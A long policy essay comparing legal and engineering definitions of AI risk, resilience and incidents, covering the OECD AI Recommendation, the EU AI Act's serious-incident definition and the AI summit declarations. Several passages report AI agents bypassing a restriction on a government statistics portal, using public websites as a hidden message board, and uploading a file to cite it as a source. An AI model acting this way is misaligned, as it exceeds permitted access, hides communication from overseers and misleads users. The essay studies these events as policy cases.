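# How law and policy define AI risk and resilience, and what the definitions cost in technical precision

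## What a legal definition has to do, and what engineers mean by risk and resilience

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often describe their concerns in terms of "risk" and "resilience". The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. California and New York have laws about "catastrophic risk" from the most advanced models. Financial regulators expect banks to be resilient, and lawmakers have begun to expect the same of AI systems. Engineers used both words first, for things they could calculate or test. The legal meanings have since diverged from the engineering ones, sometimes through carelessness but more often because a legal text has to serve purposes that a measurement does not.

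A shop's customer-service chatbot might do well in the shop's own trials, but give the wrong refund policy to a customer who misspells a product name, or promise a nonexistent discount to one who pastes in a cleverly worded paragraph. An engineer would call this system fragile. Under the AI Act it is still not a "high-risk AI system", because that category depends on the type of product or on a list of uses, and answering questions about refunds is not on the list. Its provider must make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine, but the heavier duties do not apply. A program that ranks job applications is high-risk because recruitment is on the list, even if it gives the same CV the same score every time, with or without spelling mistakes. The engineer is describing how a system behaves when conditions change, while the legislator is identifying where a bad system could seriously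 damage someone's life.

### What a definition does in a law

Unlike a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, a definition in a statute changes people's legal obligations, most obviously by determining who has them. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides a regulation's scope into what it covers, whom it covers, where it applies and from when, and he separates scope from the definitions of the terms used to state it. For example, "This law applies to AI" is a statement of scope, but it is only as precise as the law's definition of AI.

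The definition also determines what an authority has to prove. Against the maker of the CV program, the authority only has to show that employers use the program to rank applicants, not that anyone lost a job because of it. If the law's duties instead applied to software that "poses an unreasonable danger to applicants", the authority would need evidence of how often the program errs and how badly the errors hurt people, and the maker would hire experts to dispute that evidence.

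When a definition is a list, the people who wrote it have mostly decided what the law covers, whereas a vague phrase leaves that decision to a regulator, a committee of technical experts or a judge. Schuett considers the objection that courts cope with vague language all the time. He replies that vagueness moves the problem without solving it, because judges would have to work out distinctions case by case, and those distinctions would have to meet the same demands as a good statutory definition. He allows that lawyers from common-law countries, where judges make much of the law, may find this less troubling than he does.

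In its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still expressly give an agency the job of defining a term, but an agency relying only on an ambiguous word is now in a weaker position. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI legislation, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the decision that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

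Schuett gives six requirements for a legal definition and traces each to its origin. A definition must not be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation given the law's purpose. In EU law this follows from the principle of proportionality. It must not be under-inclusive, missing cases that the law exists to reach, or the law will be ineffective. It must be precise, so that one can tell clearly whether a case falls under it, and understandable, in principle even to people without expert knowledge. Both of these follow from legal certainty in the EU and from the US doctrine that a law is void if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. It should also be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. These last two are only good drafting practice, whereas a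 breach of proportionality or legal certainty can make a regulation invalid.

Schuett finds that the usual definitions of AI fail three of the requirements on this list because they include too much, miss cases that matter, and are vague. Some refer to a system's ability to achieve its goals, which excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though legislators should worry most about such a car. He considers it debatable whether the definitions are understandable and practicable, and finds that they clearly meet only the flexibility requirement. He acknowledges that his scoring is subjective.

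The requirements also conflict, as one of Schuett's examples shows. He suggests that a law might cover "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Supervised learning means training a program on examples labelled with the right answers. This definition is precise and spares harmless software. But a supplier who trains the same product mainly on unlabelled photographs could argue that the law no longer applies, although the cameras and the wrongful arrests would be the same. If the definition left out the training method, it would cover that supplier, but also older matching programs that the legislature may never have meant to regulate. The term "advanced AI" would age well, but nobody could say beforehand what it covers. Schuett concedes that a broader description of a technique is more flexible and less precise.

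Drafters often rely on terms other than "AI" to set a law's scope. Adams and colleagues observe that terms such as "developer", "deployer" or "consequential decision" frequently do more than the definition of AI to determine who is covered. Schuett similarly called the definition of AI in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act an "empty shell", because the substance lay in annexes that listed techniques and high-risk uses.

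### Rules, open standards and proxies

Legal theorists have an older way of describing the choice between a list and a vague phrase, as a choice between rules and standards. A rule has its content before anyone acts, such as "no employer may use a ranking program that has not passed an independent audit in the past twelve months". A standard, such as "employers must use ranking programs with reasonable care", gets much of its content afterwards, when somebody judges what was done. (Standards in this sense are unrelated to the technical standards that engineering bodies publish.) Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the two by cost. Rules are usually more expensive to write, but standards are more expensive to apply, because each person has to work out what they require and an adjudicator has to do so again later. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they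 can cheaply find out how it applies to them.

A rule is therefore worth the effort of drafting when the same situation comes up thousands of times, as it does with job applications. Disasters suit neither form well, because they are too rare for legislators to refine a rule by experience, and a court would give an open standard its content only after the damage. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of detail, since either can be crude or elaborate. Much of what people dislike about rules is that they catch the wrong cases, a problem that comes from crudeness and would shrink if the rules were more elaborate.

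A bright-line rule needs a criterion that officials can check, and they often can't check what legislators care about. Legislators therefore use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for it. The EU's Digital Services Act identifies very large platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users, which Adams and colleagues compare to the training-compute thresholds that now identify the most powerful AI models. Proxies are common in older fields too. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, notes in its risk lexicon that some regulatory contexts use the likelihood of compliance as a proxy for the likelihood of a hazard.

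A health care algorithm shows how a proxy can fail. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), recounts how large US health systems and insurers used a program to find the sickest patients and offer them extra care. The program predicted cost instead of illness. Black patients generated lower costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, by about $1,800 a year on average, so the program missed many of them, cutting the number of Black patients it selected by more than half. Such a program can predict costs accurately and still fail to find the sickest patients, because the link between cost and need differs between people. A legal threshold can likewise become outdated without any obvious sign.

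### Two definitions of risk

The engineering definition of risk behind most product-safety law comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Their *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is written for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a dangerous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

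The word "combination" is deliberately loose. The simplest method is to multiply probability by severity, so a 1 in 100 chance of a €10,000 injury and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a €100 million accident both come to €100. Few people would consider the two equally acceptable, and Guide 51 does not require them to. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context based on society's current values. Engineers can estimate probability and severity, but they cannot calculate what level of risk is tolerable.

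The other definition comes from the management of organisations. ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from what was expected, good or bad. Likelihood may be a measured frequency or a judgement in words. The EU's railway agency, ERA, reproduces a version of the definition from another management standard, with a note that "risk" sometimes refers only to negative consequences.

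The two give different results when applied to the same hiring tool. Kaminski describes a recruitment program that Amazon began building in 2014 and trained on ten years of applications, in which most of the successful applicants were men. By 2015 its developers had noticed that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of all-women's colleges. Amazon decided not to use it. Suppose that another firm does use such a program, 1,000 women apply, and it rejects 60 whom a fair reader would have interviewed.

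An assessor using Guide 51 can easily identify the hazard, which is that the program has learned to penalise women. The harm is harder to identify, because a lost interview is not an injury to health or damage to property or the environment. On a strict reading, the risk is close to nil, however many women the program turns away. If a legislator widens "harm" to include the violation of rights, the method partly works again. The probability is 6% for each woman who applies, but somebody still has to judge how severe a lost interview is, and there is no unit for measuring that.

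An assessor who follows ISO 31000 starts with the firm's objectives, such as filling posts quickly with capable people and avoiding lawsuits. Faster hiring affects those objectives, so the assessment covers it along with the errors. The 60 women matter only as a source of possible lawsuits, bad publicity or missed talent, unless the firm has made fair treatment one of its objectives. Rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, so the chance that one of them sues may be tiny, and an honest assessment could rate the risk as low. This approach suits the purpose of ISO 31000, which is to help organisations manage the risks they themselves face, but it is a poor fit for a law meant to protect outsiders. European standard-setters have therefore argued over which of the two definitions the AI Act requires.

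Translation can blur the distinction engineers rely on between risk and hazard. According to the 2013 entry for *risk* in Electropedia, the IEC's terminology database, the French *risque* can also mean the source of harm, which English-speaking engineers call a hazard. EU legislation has equal force in all the official languages, so the distinction may be clearer in one language version than in another.

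### What engineers mean by resilience

"Risk" has at least two definitions that people can quote, but the meaning of "resilience" is less settled. Woods (2015), a systems engineer at Ohio State University, sorted the term's technical uses into four groups, which later writers have found convenient.

The most familiar meaning of resilience is recovery, the system's return to normal after a shock. If the shop's chatbot goes down on a Saturday morning, its resilience is measured by how soon it is working again. In a second use, resilience is a synonym for robustness, the ability to absorb a range of disturbances without losing performance. The chatbot is resilient in this sense if its answers stay as good when customers misspell words or use slang, or when traffic triples.

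Woods himself is interested in what happens at the edge of that range. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) calls a system brittle if its performance collapses suddenly once events push it past its boundaries. A modest alternative is graceful degradation, where performance falls off gradually and the essential functions survive, as when the chatbot stops quoting refund terms but still takes messages. Woods sets a higher standard, "graceful extensibility", which is the ability to stretch past the boundary by bringing in new resources and changing priorities, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty event. He argues that one should measure how close the system is to saturation, meaning how much of its room for manoeuvre the current trouble has used up.

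The fourth sense is lasting adaptability, which a system has if its architecture lets it keep adapting to surprises as conditions change over the years. A shop could pass any test of the other three and still lack this one, for instance if it dismissed the last employees who know how to process refunds without the chatbot.

These properties can conflict. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, written for military planners, gives the example of composite power poles, which withstand more but are harder to restore once they fail. If a rule required only that the grid be "resilient", the utility could not tell from it which poles to buy.

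Machine-learning researchers mostly say "robustness", and they mean something narrower than any of this. In its best-known form, a model *f* is robust at an input *x*, within a distance ε, if *f*(*x* + δ) equals the correct answer *y* for every change δ whose size is at most ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds. For images, the size of a change is easy to define as the most that any pixel is altered. For chatbots, there is no agreed distance between two sentences, so testers use collections of paraphrases and known tricks. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, survey the attacks and add a slower problem called concept drift, in which an unchanged model gets worse because the world and its data change. They point out that ordinary accuracy on a fixed test set measures neither resistance to attack nor decline over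 time.

Robustness in this sense is a property of one model against a stated set of changes. It comes closest to Woods's second sense, though his "system" includes the staff and procedures around the machine. It doesn't cover recovery, since the test ends when the model gives a wrong answer. It also doesn't measure brittleness, because two models with equal scores inside ε may behave quite differently just outside it, with one doing slightly worse and the other giving absurd answers. Lasting adaptability usually depends on the people who monitor and retrain a model.

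Eigner and colleagues' definition of resilience, which they combined from several definitions by the US standards agency NIST, is much wider than the tests they survey. It covers preparing for disruption, operating through it in a degraded state if necessary, and recovering in good time, including when the environment undergoes "known or unknown changes". This is a sensible aim for engineers, but as a legal duty it would fail Schuett's requirement of precision, since no inspector can establish that a system will withstand changes nobody has thought of. Woods would probably answer that resilience is needed precisely for those unknown changes. In his account, systems break because people's model of them was wrong, and not simply because something improbable happened. If he is right, a risk assessment is weakest where resilience matters most, because it takes its probabilities from that same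 model.

### Calling a harm a risk

Kaminski, who teaches law at the University of Colorado, raises a more basic objection, that choosing to speak of risk rather than harm or danger already builds in major assumptions. Courts usually deal with harm that has already happened to someone, while risk concerns what may happen across a population in the future. People avoid dangers but take on risks for the sake of some benefit. So a legislature that describes biased hiring software as a risk has tacitly assumed that firms will keep using the software and that the job is to make it less biased. Kaminski borrows the term "techno-correctionist" for this habit of repairing a technology without asking whether anyone should use it.

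She argues that the tools of risk regulation were developed for things that can be counted. They suit a permitted level of a toxic chemical far better than a demand that a program be fair, and harms that are hard to count tend to be left out. She also warns that experts may make a policy decision and present it as a technical one. Her example is the regulation of carcinogens in food, where officials had animal studies, needed a figure for people, and settled on a conversion factor of one hundred. The factor looked scientific but was largely a choice about how cautious to be. Guide 51 makes the value judgment more explicit by referring to the values of society. But the people who apply it are often a standards committee or the manufacturer, and neither has any special claim to know what society will tolerate.

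The usual reply is that the alternative, suing for damages afterwards, suits AI badly. An injured person must show what caused the injury, but the system may be opaque even to its makers, and expert witnesses are expensive. Many of the harms are small and spread over thousands of people, or have not happened yet. Kaminski has made parts of this argument herself, and in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* she grants that these problems are hard for traditional liability.

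Her account of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, in Arizona in March 2018, supports the reply. The criminal case concerned the backup driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecuting the driver would not have fixed the problems found by investigators who looked at the whole system. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, although it was well known that lone operators tend to stop paying attention. It had also overridden the car's built-in Volvo braking system, which in Volvo's tests would have avoided the crash in 17 cases out of 20.

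The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a country can have both risk regulation and lawsuits, and none of the measures Kaminski reviewed shields companies from liability. Her complaint about techno-correction is weaker against the AI Act, which bans some uses outright, than against the lighter American proposals, under which a company assesses its own product and then goes ahead with it. Her most practical criticism is that nearly all the effort goes into assessment before release. She found that the laws and drafts of the time made too little use of what she calls the tools of resilience, such as mandatory kill switches, emergency training, and thresholds at which an operator must shut a system down.

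## The OECD Recommendation: definitions that many governments could adopt

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019, years before the AI Act took effect. This non-binding text was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and it included a description of safe AI that governments had agreed on. Parts of its wording have since appeared in an EU regulation, a European treaty and American statutes.

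In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy decided to form a group of experts, which came to include more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Government delegates then turned its paper into a draft Recommendation, approved it in March and passed it to ministers, who adopted it on 22 May 2019.

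An OECD Decision binds member countries, but a Recommendation does not. Governments that sign up to a Recommendation make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The OECD's 1960 founding convention requires members' mutual agreement to adopt a Recommendation, so any member can block one by opposing it, but a member can abstain without blocking it. The first Trump administration endorsed the AI Recommendation, according to the HR Policy Association's *OECD Releases Recommendations for Responsible Stewardship of Artificial Intelligence*. By the end of 2023, eight non-members had signed up, including Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and Ukraine. The G20, which includes China and Russia, drew its own AI principles from the Recommendation in June 2019.

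The drafters therefore needed wording that very different legal systems could accept. They defined five terms: AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders. They did not define risk, harm, safety or robustness, although the Recommendation's fourth principle depends on all of them.

### The principle on robustness, security and safety

Under this principle, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". In machine learning, a model is robust against a stated set of changes, and here the set is "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". Product-safety lawyers would recognise most of that list, since manufacturers often have to plan for foreseeable misuse. "Other adverse conditions" has no boundary, so nobody could write a complete test for it, although it may cover the surprises that Woods cares about.

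In those conditions the systems should "function appropriately" and not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Like "tolerable" in Guide 51, "unreasonable" requires someone to judge how much risk is too much. The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, refers readers to existing consumer protection rules, which already identify unreasonable safety risks. Each government has to work out with stakeholders how far those rules apply to AI.

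If a driver-assistance system fails to brake for a pedestrian in 3 of 1,000 trials, the principle doesn't tell a test engineer whether that is acceptable. One country could license the system and another could ban it while both followed the Recommendation. This latitude makes the word easy for governments to adopt, but it also means engineers can't use the word as a pass mark.

Ministers revised the principle in May 2024. They added security risks to the 2019 version, which mentioned only an unreasonable "safety risk". They also moved its provisions on traceable data and decisions and on systematic risk management to the principle on accountability, because officials had concluded that these applied to every principle. In the list of risks that moved with them, "bias" became "harmful bias", and ministers added labour and intellectual property rights. The list now includes safety, security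 and privacy as examples of human rights, so the document treats safety as a property of a machine in one principle and as a human right in the next.

The most important addition is a clause on control, which says that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". In a report on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) traced the idea to discussions about humans losing control of AI at the summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. This clause is easier to test than the rest of the principle, because an engineer can check whether a system stops when an operator tells it to. But the words "as appropriate" let each government or company decide which systems need such a mechanism. The OECD's report, dated nine days before ministers adopted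 the final text, described the proposed clause without those words. The clause also comes close to what Woods calls recovery and graceful degradation, though the principle never uses the word "resilience".

A further new clause asks for mechanisms to protect the integrity of information "where technically feasible".

There is little evidence that any of this works. The 2024 report finds "progress" in implementing the principle and cites policies such as Canada's algorithmic impact assessments, a planned Turkish inventory of national data, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. None of these is evidence that an AI system became more robust. The principle is so broad that almost any policy on AI and safety counts as implementing it. Some adherents told the OECD that they struggled most with turning the principles into practical measures, and several wanted technical standards and certification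 to go with them.

### What the loose wording bought

The OECD's definition of an AI system has influenced binding law far more than its principle on safety. In 2019 the definition covered machines that pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The US Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Chatbots and image generators then made the definition look dated, and the OECD revised it in November 2023. The objectives may now be explicit or implicit, the outputs include "content", and the system "infers" from its input how to produce them. In a separate sentence, the OECD notes that systems differ in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

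EU negotiators, who were finishing the AI Act at the time, adopted the new definition. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI and California's 2025 law on frontier models use close variants. This helps companies, which will get similar answers in many places when they ask whether a product counts as AI, but the definitions still differ. The AI Act turns the OECD's remark about autonomy into a condition for counting as an AI system. The American statute of 2020 kept its reference to human-defined objectives when the OECD updated its text.

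Governments mostly put the principles into non-binding documents like the Recommendation. The OECD's report names the British and Israeli guidance for regulators and the national strategies of Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye. It identifies borrowed wording in two binding texts, the AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty, and in both that wording defines the technology. Governments could agree on what AI is more easily than on how much danger from it to accept. The declarations of the later AI summits show the same difficulty in agreeing on danger.

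### Two other international texts

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It gives no single definition of AI, because a definition would have to change with the technology. The OECD's revision of its own definition two years later suggests that this concern was reasonable. The UNESCO text describes AI systems loosely, as systems that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. A legislature can't copy that description into a statute, because people can disagree about whether software resembles intelligent behaviour.

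The UNESCO text is stricter on safety than the OECD's but uses the concept less carefully. It equates "safety risks" with unwanted harms, which erases the distinction between possible and actual injury, and it calls for preventing and eliminating them. An engineer working with Guide 51 could not promise that, because some residual risk always remains.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Unlike the OECD and UNESCO texts, the convention binds the states that ratify it. It copies the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word. On risk, its first article is much closer to Guide 51 than either Recommendation is, because states must adjust their measures to the severity and probability of adverse impacts. The impacts, however, are on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One can estimate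 the probability that a hiring program rejects a qualified woman, but it is much harder to say what to count when estimating the probability that a recommendation algorithm damages democracy.

The convention also gives states considerable freedom. For private companies, a state may apply the convention's obligations directly or take other appropriate measures to the same end. Here too, governments secured agreement by allowing discretion, even in a binding treaty.

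Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé argue in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), a post on the OECD's AI blog, that nobody can confidently estimate the probability or severity of many emerging risks, because there is little historical evidence and a model's behaviour in tests does not always predict its behaviour in use. They recommend a guide that aims to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and keep room to adapt. If they are right, a duty to weigh severity and probability is least informative for the newest systems, which worry governments most.

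### Incidents, hazards and the line between them

To find out whether AI systems harm people, governments need to count the cases, so they need to agree on what a case is. The OECD published its definitions in May 2024 in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which drew on a review of more than 30 standards and laws. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the definitions took over 18 months of talks among experts and officials.

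The definitions mainly distinguish actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads "directly or indirectly" to a listed harm. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. A serious incident involves graver forms of the same harms. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

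Perset and Aranda aligned their serious incident with the one in the draft AI Act, now Article 3(49), but the two still differ.

| | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident | AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | The same | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system |
| People | Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
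| Critical infrastructure | Disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Serious violation or serious breach | Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| Other interests | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to any of these | Serious harm to property or the environment |
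| Harm that could have happened but did not | AI hazard | Serious AI hazard | Not covered |

The word "hazard" confuses readers trained on Guide 51. In the guide, a bare electric cable is a hazard, and the risk is the probability and severity of electrocution. Someone who touches the cable while the power happens to be off has had a near miss. Perset and Aranda use "hazard" for sources of harm, which can include flaws in a system's design or training, but also for near misses and for risks, to the extent that they could lead to incidents.

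This also makes hazards hard to count. If a popular chatbot will explain how to make a weapon when a user phrases the question cleverly, it is unclear whether that is one hazard or one for each person who tries it. The definition also sets no threshold for "plausibly". It suits a register meant to collect reports of as many problems as possible, but not a statistic meant for comparing countries.

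### An agent in the wrong files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on Australian health spending during an internal evaluation. It bypassed a restriction on a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and opened files that were not public. The files held aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's report *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. On 10 September, it notified the agency that runs the portal through the agency's general email address.

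Under the OECD's definitions, the event is at least a hazard, because an agent that gets past one barrier could plausibly get past the next and open patient records. Whether it is also an incident depends on the last item in the list of harms, which includes harm to property. Nobody was injured, nobody has reported a disruption of the service, and aggregate statistics don't identify any patient. But Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational harm to organisations as harm to property, and the breach embarrassed a government agency and led to an official investigation. Officials could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to record a hazard or an incident.

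If the same thing happened to a portal in an EU country, it would almost certainly fall short of a serious incident under the AI Act, which has no lower category. If even one patient file were opened, the event could qualify, because the Act's clause on fundamental rights does not require the infringement to be serious. The OECD definition, with which the Act is supposed to align, does require this. Even then, OpenAI might argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

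In another case, in spring 2026, a group of OpenAI agents used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board without breaking into them. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, a commentary for a compliance-training firm, Hennis (2026) concludes that the wiki case meets none of the four harms in Article 3(49). He describes this as his own inference from the text, since no regulator has ruled on it.

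OpenAI reported the case to the European Commission anyway. The Commission confirmed the filing in September but has not said which provision it was filed under, Hennis notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026). He points to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and companies must take near misses into account when they reassess their models. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it before or after Reuters exposed the case.

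The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that Article 3(49) also has many undefined or vague terms, which industry has criticised. The Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, reads "incident or malfunctioning" broadly, to include misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. Under that reading, the list of harms is nearly all that limits what counts as a serious incident.

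Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system and one occurrence. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, although nobody had arranged it. The OECD's wording handles this better because it covers "one or more" systems and a series of events. Perset and Aranda also explicitly include interactions between agents.

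### From definitions to a register

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns the OECD's definitions into a reporting form. It collects 88 candidate questions from four existing systems and keeps 29, of which seven are mandatory. A reporter must give a title, a description, supporting material, details about themselves, the AI system's connection to the event, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that built it are optional. This makes it easier for outsiders to report, but investigators would struggle to tell whether two reports describe the same failure. National regulators may make more of the questions compulsory, and the framework does not replace their own rules. The European Commission says it wants the EU's reporting rules to align with the framework.

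The severity question offers five main answers: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. This scale combines whether harm happened with how bad it was or could have been, so a near miss that might have killed hundreds of people ranks below a minor injury. Perset and Aranda had also left each country to decide what "serious" means, so regulators in two countries can classify the same event differently.

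The OECD's public register, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, collects cases from news reports. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts them into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks which are getting more or less attention. A conference talk on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reports that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related events in the data is stable. These results are weak evidence of how often AI causes harm, because they depend on what journalists find and choose to cover. For example, the Medicare breach could not have appeared in the register in the three months before OpenAI told the Australian government about it.

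Some newer proposals start from how a system behaves. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models act in unintended ways, whether or not anyone was harmed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from October 2025 in which a model under test could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and later tried to cite it as a source. OpenAI's senior safety staff decide which cases need further investigation, and the company says it still has to develop more objective criteria. California's law on frontier models already treats one kind of deception by a model as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt.

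Australia may go further. After the Medicare breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to report, within a fixed time, improper behaviour by their models and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to report the breach regardless of what the agent found in the files.

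## Summit declarations and renamed institutes: which risks governments agree to name

Governments have also tried to agree on the dangers of AI at a series of summits that began in the United Kingdom in November 2023. The joint texts are nonbinding political statements. The OECD's drafters needed wording that no member would block, whereas a summit's host can publish a text with whichever governments are willing to sign. None of the texts in the table defines risk. The governments chose which dangers to name and what to promise about them, and their choices changed from one text to the next.

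| Text | Name for the danger | Catastrophe or loss of control | Thresholds | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Safety risks" at the frontier of AI | Both | None | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "Severe risks" | Loss of control, described as evading human oversight | Proposals hoped for before the next summit | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but did not join |
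| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information | Neither | None | About 60 countries, including China, and the EU; the UK and the US declined |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Malicious use and loss of control | Loss of control | None; a common framework for evaluation instead | Six countries and ten companies; the UK, Japan and the US took part without signing |

### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

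The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was the first summit declaration and contained the strongest description of AI risk. In it, governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named two sources of substantial risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean whether an AI system pursues what people want it to. The governments' commitments were much weaker than their warning. They agreed to study the risks together, write policies that could differ with national circumstances, and meet again.

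On the second day, a smaller group reached the more practical agreement, which was to work together on testing models before release, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies, and China is not among them. Rights groups and labour organisations objected to the summit's emphasis, warning that doomsday predictions could overshadow the harm that some AI systems already do, as Context's *Britain's AI Summit* reported. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked for attention to "the full spectrum" of risks, and six months later ministers used that phrase in Seoul.

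The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) uses "severe" where the Bletchley Declaration used "catastrophic", but it describes the risks more precisely. It identifies two severe risks: a model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might have the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Capability is what a model can do when testers push it as hard as they can, and propensity is what it tends to do when nobody pushes it.

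The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". In the terms of Guide 51, that is the risk before protective measures, rather than residual risk. A threshold defined this way is easier to test, because evaluators can remove a model's safeguards and measure what it can do. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. According to the UK government, 16 companies separately promised to set thresholds, with input from governments, for risks they would consider unmanageable. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

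The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits, took note of the companies' promises, and wrote mostly about access, sustainability and jobs. Experts who saw a draft called it a "wasted opportunity", according to Transformer's *Leaked*. The British government refused to sign, saying that the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated these reasons almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

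The United States gave no reasons for declining to sign, but Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The Law Gazette therefore concluded that the two governments had apparently declined for opposing reasons, the British because they found the text too vague and the Americans because they disliked regulation. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* reported that a Downing Street spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington.

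The summits' names had changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India chose the theme "Welfare for all, happiness for all", which mentions no risks. But when Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited the G20 countries to the summit in November 2025, he called for a global compact with human oversight, safety by design and strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, according to Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

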